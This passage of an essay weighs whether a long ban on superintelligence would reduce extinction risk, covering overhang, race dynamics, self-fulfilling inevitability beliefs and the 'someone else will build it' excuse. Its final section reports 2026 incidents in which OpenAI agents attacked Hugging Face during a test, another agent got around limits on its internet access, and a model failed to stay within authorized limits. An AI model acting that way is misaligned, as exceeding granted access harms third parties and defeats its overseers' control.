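At the current death rate, about 86 percent of people alive now would live to see the end of the ban. If the chance that the problem is solvable is 50 percent, about 62 percent of people alive now would survive the whole period, compared with 50 percent if developers launched today. If that chance is 10 percent, about 47 percent would survive, which is worse than launching today. The ban improves their odds of survival when the chance is above about 18 percent, or a little more after allowing for their ageing.

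If the yearly risk of extinction from other causes is 0.1 percent, a 20-year ban is worthwhile for future generations when the chance of solving the problem is above about 2 percent. Someone who is nearly sure that the problem is unsolvable might therefore oppose the ban for the sake of people alive now but support it for their descendants.

If safety is unsolvable and superintelligence is almost certain to kill everyone, safety research achieves nothing, but people alive now still gain from every year the ban lasts. They lose almost nothing by waiting, because there was hardly any chance that superintelligence would save them. The ban does worst when the risk is moderate and never falls. If the risk stays at 20 percent, each year of delay means tens of millions of deaths that a safe superintelligence would probably have prevented, and the risk is still 20 percent when the ban ends.

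## How a ban that fails could do harm

A ban that collapses after 20 or 30 years could also leave the world in more danger than no ban at all. It might leave the work to less careful people, let chips and ideas pile up for a sudden rush of development, erase the leading country's advantage, or push safety researchers into other careers. This is probably the best practical argument against a ban, because it holds even if the ban is only likely to fail.

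### Who keeps building

Companies with lawyers, shareholders and safety teams would be the first to obey a ban. Anyone who carried on would probably care less about the law, and perhaps about safety. The leaders of a secret project also couldn't ask outsiders to check its work, and they would have reason to hurry before somebody found them.

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent if a careful developer builds superintelligence first and 60 percent if a reckless one does. Without a ban, the careful developer has an 80 percent chance of finishing first, so the overall risk is 28 percent. With a ban, only the reckless developer tries, and the overall risk falls if that developer has less than about a 47 percent chance of succeeding. Someone who is sure that every ban eventually fails will put that chance at 100 percent and expect the ban to raise the risk from 28 to 60 percent.

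The careful developer in this example may be unrealistically careful, since lawful companies in a race also cut corners. If competition raised that developer's risk from 20 to 45 percent, the average risk without a ban would be 48 percent. The ban would then do harm only if the reckless developer had more than an 80 percent chance of succeeding despite it.

Governments could run the most serious secret programmes, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. Monitoring that deters a government that weighs the risks will usually cost less than monitoring that catches one determined to cheat. In Gan's illustrative example, a 32 percent chance that inspectors find a secret project before it catches up with the paused rival is enough to deter the lagging country, because discovery would restart the race and wipe out its gains. A government that cheated anyway would have a 68 percent chance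 of escaping detection. Cutting that to 5 percent would take about eight times as much monitoring, which would cost more than four times what the agreement is worth to either country.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?* (If Anyone Builds It) that governments could enforce a ban today without intruding much on ordinary people, because cutting-edge AI still needs huge numbers of specialized chips and a great deal of electricity. They want the treaty to forbid government projects as well as private ones. But they think a laptop might be enough for meaningful AI development in ten years if chips and algorithms keep improving, so a late ban would be more likely to miss the reckless builders.

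### Overhang

An overhang is a stock of unused hardware or knowledge that allows a sudden jump in capability once a restriction ends. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes a hypothetical worldwide ban on AI progress that ends completely after five years. Chips would keep improving during the ban, so developers could train much larger systems as soon as it ended. Capability might then rise extremely fast, leaving safety researchers less time to study each new generation of models and the public less time to get used to it.

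Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal, shows how large an overhang could become. In *AI 2040*, the scenario that sets out the plan, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The plan holds back software but lets the stock of chips keep growing. The group partly agrees with the inevitability objection. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

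Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* considers what would happen if the deal collapsed. The world's computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly design better AI systems, would be about five times as fast with ten times as much computing power. An explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would therefore take about two weeks in 2033 and a day or less in 2040. More companies and countries would have enough chips to attempt one. A cheat could also use published techniques that the deal had kept everyone from using.

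How much this matters depends on how great the danger would be without a deal. Forethought points out that if an intelligence explosion were already 99 percent likely to kill everyone, a faster one could hardly be much worse. But if a shortage of chips would have prevented any explosion, and the risk of extinction was only 10 percent, the extra chips could make a moderate danger much worse.

The history of other technologies gives this worry little support. AI Impacts looked for similar jumps and found them uncommon. Land speed records are a partial example, but the jump did not last. The growth of the US Navy between the world wars looks somewhat similar, but probably had different causes. A reader's comment on AI Impacts suggests why AI might be an exception. Progress in AI may depend mainly on computing power, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause, whereas progress in many other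 fields depends mainly on research into the technology itself.

An overhang can even reduce the risk, as Gan shows in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. He imagines a company that pauses for a year when AI has just become able to automate software engineering, and learns nothing about safety during the pause. When it resumes, it has four times as much computing power, so it spends less time with each of the later, more dangerous systems. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 70 percent. But if the company starts the pause more than about 13 months after that point, the pause raises the risk, because the company spends the year with a more dangerous system.

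This result assumes that advancing twice as fast makes each month of the advance twice as dangerous. The advance also takes half as long, so its total danger stays the same. If doubling the speed made each month four times as dangerous, the total danger would double, and an overhang could easily do harm.

A ban can prevent much of the overhang by restricting chips and research as well as large training runs. Scher and colleagues want limits on research, as do Yudkowsky and Soares on If Anyone Builds It. Forethought suggests a looser approach, in which governments halt construction of chip factories and data centres but let software advance slowly. If the deal collapsed, developers would have to build more factories before they could use vast amounts of computing power. But software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does, and the resulting systems might be harder to understand.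 Forethought still leans towards starting this way, because governments could allow more chips later, whereas few would agree to destroy data centres already built.

Plan A relies on the threat of destroying data centres. The United States would put nearly all of its data centres in Mongolia, where China could destroy them if the Americans cheated, and China would put its own in Canada for the same reason. Forethought doubts that either government would carry out the threat. If China destroyed the American data centres, it would lose its own in return, along with much of its economy. The Americans might also have already copied their best systems to somewhere safer.

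### A closer race

In the discussion of Sharpe's essay, Carl Shulman argued that if the United States slowed down without an agreement, its lead over China would shrink. The closer the race is when countries reach AGI and superintelligence, the less time the leader can spare for safety work. A country with a year's lead can stop for several months at the most dangerous moment, but one with a week's lead cannot. An early pause uses up the lead while systems are not yet very dangerous.

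Shulman supports international agreements, but he compares a pause by the United States alone to NATO immediately destroying all its nuclear weapons and then facing extortion from Russia and China. He also wants campaigners to consider what happens if they never get a worldwide agreement. A national pause might make an agreement only slightly more likely, but leave everyone much worse off if none is reached.

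A commenter called Larks described three ways Shulman could be wrong. The other country might gain such a large lead that it had more slack than anyone had before. It might also pause, because it had less reason to hurry. Or it might slow down because it had been copying the leader's models and smuggling its chips. Shulman replied that the first two were possible but less likely. He saw some truth in the third, but still expected the gap to narrow. He also thought most of the slowdown would come early, when it would do less good.

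China's progress in AI seems to depend a good deal on copying American work. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of its progress comes from American models and algorithms. Racing may not protect the lead, since China could steal the models American companies build. A country that slowed down while improving its security might end up further ahead than one that raced.

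Gan simulated two countries, a leader and a follower, using the project's rough estimates. If both race, the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent. If the leader pauses for 12 months to do safety research, the chance falls to 29 percent, though the follower has caught up by the end of the pause. The 29 percent figure assumes that the first country to finish can end the danger from the other. If the follower instead carries on with its own less safe system, the chance is 94 percent with the pause and 99 percent in a race.

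Some restrictions are more dangerous than racing. In the same simulation, a cap on the leader's monthly risk lowers the danger posed by the leader's own systems from 75 to 65 percent. But it raises the danger to the world from 80 to 97 percent, because the follower draws close when both countries' systems are at their most dangerous.

### Lost skills

Thirty years is most of a career, so people who had trained and tested the largest models would retire during a ban that long. Their successors would have worked only with old or weak systems. If the ban then collapsed, the field could regain funding much faster than experience.

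Suppose that safety researchers produce ten useful results a year, but a tenth of existing results become obsolete or are forgotten each year. The stock of useful results levels off near 100. It reaches about 96 after 30 years, so further decades would add almost nothing. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* gives an example in which a company must pause for about 17 months of safety research to keep later danger below a fixed limit. If early research is less productive and its results fade, the company needs almost 36 months.

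Some safety research does not need frontier models. An alignment researcher interviewed by Tom Reed thinks experiments on such models can only approximate superintelligence from below, and that theory should complement them. Theorists could keep working under a ban. Meanwhile, people who know how to build powerful systems would retire, which would slow the rush to build them if the ban collapsed. Safety could therefore gain ground on capability if governments kept paying for safety research. But they might lose interest in funding decades of work on a machine that was illegal to build.

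### How many countries join

If only the leading country bans superintelligence, Shulman's argument applies from the first day. Foreign companies can carry on openly, and some may be less careful than the companies that stopped. Overhang is a smaller problem, because other countries keep using new chips and ideas as they appear.

If most countries join the ban, the one that builds superintelligence is likely to be whichever holdout worries least about the danger or most wants the power. The members could refuse to sell it chips, and it would have no new foreign models to copy. But it might already have chips that nobody monitors, which the AI Futures Project calls "dark compute". The project wants governments to start limiting such chips before an agreement begins. If the holdout made progress anyway, the members would have to stop it by force or resume their own work after losing time and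 staff.

If every country able to build superintelligence joins the ban, none can openly get ahead while it holds. Gan estimates a 27 percent chance of catastrophe after a 12-month mutual pause and 7 percent after a 24-month one. But he assumes that both countries keep to the agreement and that the first to finish ends the danger from the other. Without the second assumption, the chance after a 24-month pause is 79 percent.

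A late collapse of a worldwide ban could be the most dangerous failure, because it could combine a large overhang with a close race. In Plan A, the United States' share of the world's computing power falls from 80 percent before the deal to 35 percent in 2040, while China's rises from 8 to 20 percent, according to Forethought. Companies also publish their algorithms. If the deal collapsed, the two countries would be much closer rivals than when they signed it. A ban that froze the number of chips would avoid some of this, but poorer countries might refuse to sign an agreement that kept them permanently behind.

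### Thirty years, then a worse gamble

Suppose that building superintelligence now carries a 25 percent risk of killing everyone, and that a ban would hold for 30 years, then fail and be followed by a race with a 40 percent risk. Someone who cares mainly about future generations should reject this ban, because 30 extra years are worth very little compared with a 15 percentage point increase in the risk of losing the whole future.

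People alive now would disagree about the ban. Suppose a woman would otherwise live another 40 years, but would live *V* years from the day somebody built a safe superintelligence. She can expect 0.75*V* years if developers build it now. With the ban, she can expect 30 + 0.6*V* years, which is more if *V* is below 200. A man with 20 years left would die before the ban ended, so he should prefer building now if *V* is above about 27.

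The comparison also assumes that the ban will certainly collapse. Suppose instead that it has a probability *q* of collapsing, and otherwise lasts until researchers have cut the risk to 5 percent. The average risk with the ban is then 0.4*q* + 0.05(1 − *q*), which is below 25 percent if *q* is below about 57 percent. A supporter can therefore think the ban is slightly more likely than not to collapse and still prefer it.

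An opponent also has to explain why the risk would rise to 40 percent. If 30 years of research would have halved the original risk to 12.5 percent, then careless builders, an overhang and a closer race would together have to more than triple that figure to reach 40 percent. The opponent must believe this, or believe that research under a ban would achieve little.

Opponents also need good reason to trust the 25 percent figure, since people who want to build superintelligence have a motive to underestimate the danger. Even honest builders might accept too much risk. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept bigger gambles than humanity as a whole should. He worried that better safety techniques might therefore not reduce the overall danger, because they could lead such people to go ahead.

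If building superintelligence now carried a 50 percent risk, the ban would reduce the danger even if it were certain to collapse into a race with a 40 percent risk. Yudkowsky and Soares think the present risk is close to 100 percent, so by their estimate a ban that collapsed this way would still reduce the danger greatly.

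## Whether belief in inevitability helps make it true

A ban is more likely to collapse if people expect it to. A government that expects its rivals to cheat will prepare to cheat too, and a company that expects the ban to end in ten years will try to keep its best engineers. Predicting that somebody will build superintelligence can therefore affect whether it gets built, because the people who hear the prediction include those who could build it.

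In the game with two rivals and a 60 percent chance of losing control, a country does better by building only if it thinks the other is more than about 38 percent likely to build. Suppose both governments trust the same forecaster. If she puts the chance that each will build at 50 percent, both build, but if she puts it at 20 percent, neither does. The dangers and rewards are the same in both cases, so her forecast determines the outcome.

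Governments have raced against projects that barely existed or didn't exist at all. The United States raced against a German atomic bomb project, and Brazil may have raced against an Argentine one.

*On Inevitability* describes how the same belief could affect three groups today. AI executives conclude that they must build superintelligence first and build it well. Security officials conclude that their country must beat China. Many safety researchers look for ways to make superintelligence go well and never consider trying to stop it, so the belief removes some of the most likely opponents of building it. The essay offers no survey to show how common this reasoning is, and Yudkowsky and Soares are obvious exceptions among safety researchers. *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?* (Eisikovits, 2024) adds that talk of an arms race distracts from the possibility of working with adversaries to limit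 military AI.

Expectations could also affect a ban already in force. Suppose that if people expect it to last, few students learn the forbidden skills, and the ban has a 0.5 percent chance of failing each year. If people expect it to fail, companies stockpile chips and governments prepare secret projects, and the yearly chance is 5 percent. The ban then has an 86 percent chance of lasting 30 years in the first case and 21 percent in the second. These numbers are invented, but they show how either expectation, if widely held, could turn out to be right.

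### Builders who would go ahead anyway

Belief in inevitability has much less effect on someone who would gain from building superintelligence even if nobody else did. In the same game, both countries are in this position whenever the chance of losing control is below one half. Expecting the other to hold back would not stop either country from building, although penalties might. Belief would still matter indirectly, because governments are unlikely to pay for inspectors unless they think an agreement could work.

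Suppose there are ten companies. The first will build superintelligence whatever happens, the second will build it if at least one other does, the third if at least two others do, and so on. All ten end up building it. If the second company becomes slightly more cautious and waits for two others, only the first builds it. This small change in one company's attitude removes nine builders and lets inspectors concentrate on the one that remains. But a permanent ban fails if even one company succeeds, so persuasion alone would not save it.

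A government can't safely choose to be optimistic about a ban just because optimism would help the ban last. If a rival is secretly building superintelligence, the optimistic government will fall behind. It needs evidence that the rival has stopped, which is one reason inspections matter even when nobody is cheating.

### "If I don't, someone else will"

People also use the forecast to excuse their own work. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, reports that several Anthropic employees said online that the kinds of AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years. Newport doubts that Anthropic or OpenAI can build superintelligence. But anyone who shares the employees' fear and keeps working needs a justification, and can find one in the belief that the technology is inevitable. The founders of Mechanize write that engineers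 can either speed up automation themselves or leave others to start it.

*It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, by the philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975), examines this excuse using the example of a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. He agrees that his country should not do this research, but says, correctly, that somebody else will do it if he refuses. Glover points out that if this excuse justifies taking the job, it also justifies working as a hired killer or a gas chamber guard, since somebody will always take those jobs.

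Glover thought the usual replies failed. One is to ask, "What if everyone did that?" He answered that a full description of the act includes the fact that an equally qualified person would otherwise take the job, and nothing would change if everyone took jobs under that condition. Another reply is to keep one's own hands clean whatever happens. Glover called this the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's remark that lies may come into the world but not through him, and objected that other people may suffer for the sake of those clean hands. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) explains that he thought an act that really made no difference would not be wrong.

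Glover answered that refusing to do weapons research usually does make a difference. The scientist could do useful research instead, whereas his replacement might not have done useful work even without the weapons job. His refusal may lead colleagues who respect him to think less of weapons research, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. He admitted that these effects might not be enough for an obscure scientist with a large family to feed and no other prospects.

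The physicist Joseph Rotblat, for example, left the American bomb project in late 1944 after learning that Germany was not close to a bomb. His departure probably barely delayed the project. But he spent the following decades working for arms control through the Pugwash conferences, with which he shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize.

Glover also described "spirals", in which each person's act changes what others do. When people sell a currency, confidence falls and more people sell. Refusals could spread similarly among AI researchers. Glover wrote that acts of moral independence "help to create a climate where social pressures are less". But he warned that people often can't tell where a spiral will start or how fast it will grow.

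Kagan (2011) discusses cases in which many people together cause a bad result although no single act seems to matter. In Glover's example, 100 armed bandits each steal one villager's lunch of 100 beans. The next week, each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. Nobody would miss one bean, but the villagers still go hungry, and Glover thinks each bandit is responsible for one lunch. Similarly, if 1,000 engineers together bring superintelligence forward by two years, each engineer's share is about 18 hours. This reasoning applies to timing, which is a matter of degree. Whether anyone *ever* builds superintelligence is all or nothing, more like an election result, and a single engineer may well have no effect on that.

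### The replacement, and the replacement's replacement

In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2014) measures a worker's effect by subtracting what a replacement would have done. If a charity worker saves ten lives a week and her replacement would have saved nine, her effect is one life a week. He argued that someone might therefore do more good by taking a well-paid job at a petrochemical company and giving away much of the money. He did not extend this argument to "reprehensible" careers, such as being a hit man, which are typically illegal. Building superintelligence is legal today, but a criminal ban would make it more like those careers.

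The careers charity 80,000 Hours apologized in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) for sometimes presenting the idea too simply. An employer may not find anyone else at the same salary, and the person it wanted most is often much better than the next candidate. Even a worker who does only half as much harm as it appears can still do a lot if the apparent harm is great. The charity also observed that it is still wrong to shoot someone whom a hitman is about to shoot anyway.

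The replacement also usually leaves another job, which someone else may then fill. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, calls this chain of replacements the "Iteration Effect". If an AI company fills a vacancy by hiring from a competitor, the competitor slows down, and if it hires a safety researcher to work on capabilities, safety research loses someone.

Suppose a researcher leaves the leading AI project, which delays it by a month while her replacement catches up. If superintelligence would kill everyone, the world's 8.2 billion people gain about 680 million years of life in total. If it would be safe and end almost all deaths, about 5 million people whom it could have saved die during the delay. Assuming that each of them would have lived another 40 years, and that the delay doesn't change the risk, leaving saves more years of life than it loses when the risk of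 catastrophe is above about 23 percent. Her choice has large effects either way, even though she is replaceable, and knowing that someone else will build superintelligence doesn't help her judge whether the delay is good or bad.

The excuse is more convincing if a rival is close behind. If the rival is only a week behind, her departure delays superintelligence by a week and lets the rival win. That could easily do more harm than good if the rival is less careful, since one extra percentage point of risk means about 82 million expected deaths. But researchers at the rival company may think their own company is the more careful one.

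A month may not be an exaggeration for the best researchers. According to Drago, Meta offered one researcher a billion dollars, and when he refused, it reportedly had to add another half a billion to persuade him. A company would be unlikely to pay that much if the next candidate were nearly as good. Most employees are much easier to replace, and a researcher who only moves from one leading company to another may not slow the field at all.

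### Who gains from the forecast

Drago thinks the founders of Mechanize call automation inevitable because they are recruiting and need talented people to believe it. The journalist Garrison Lovely made a similar charge in the Guardian in July 2025. Eisikovits says AI companies have an obvious interest in people seeing their products as inevitable, because they make their living from selling them. O'Sullivan writes in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that technology's "prophets" present themselves as the only people who can make superintelligence safe.

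They may be right about the motive, but a motive doesn't refute a claim. Bell and Gray filed their telephone papers on the same day, no matter who cites it. People may also start an AI company because they already think AI is inevitable. Drago has a commercial interest of his own, too. Motive matters more when the only evidence is somebody's word, as when an executive says that competitors would never agree to stop.

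Drago also accuses believers in inevitability of inconsistency. Marx called revolution a law of history but wrote a pamphlet to start one, and Calvin preached to people whose fate he thought God had already settled. The charge is weaker than it sounds, because people can speed up something that would happen anyway, and Barnett and colleagues say openly that they want to. But if recruits can speed up automation, engineers who refuse to join can slow it down, so Mechanize can't consistently tell them that their help matters but their refusal would make no difference.

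### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 some leading companies did briefly pause some training. During a test in July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and, according to its *Path to Astra*, held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September another OpenAI agent got around limits on its internet access. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI said it would pause most work on its most capable models and resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized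 limits in tests.

Staff signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, ETV Bharat reported.

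These events count against the fatalist claim that companies will keep going whatever anyone decides, since OpenAI gave up training time and a planned release while its competitors were free to continue. But its competitors did continue. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon two days after the report that OpenAI had shelved its model. Amodei also asked for coordination on pace without promising that Anthropic would slow down alone, as one would expect from a company that feared being left behind.

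On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on superintelligence that go further than a two-week pause but are still part of a plan to build it gradually.

The pauses are much weaker evidence about a permanent ban. Even a 30-year ban would last about 780 times as long as OpenAI's two-week pause. The companies kept their chips and staff, chose their own terms, and could expect to resume. They were also reacting to recent accidents, which a successful ban would make rarer.

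The pauses may have done more to change expectations than the letter or the essay, because stopping work requires a much larger sacrifice from a company than agreeing with an essay does. A company that sees a competitor give up a release has some reason to doubt that the competitor will race no matter what. But it can't easily check what the competitor is still training in private. If outside evaluators could confirm that a training run had stopped, other companies would have a better reason to stop theirs.
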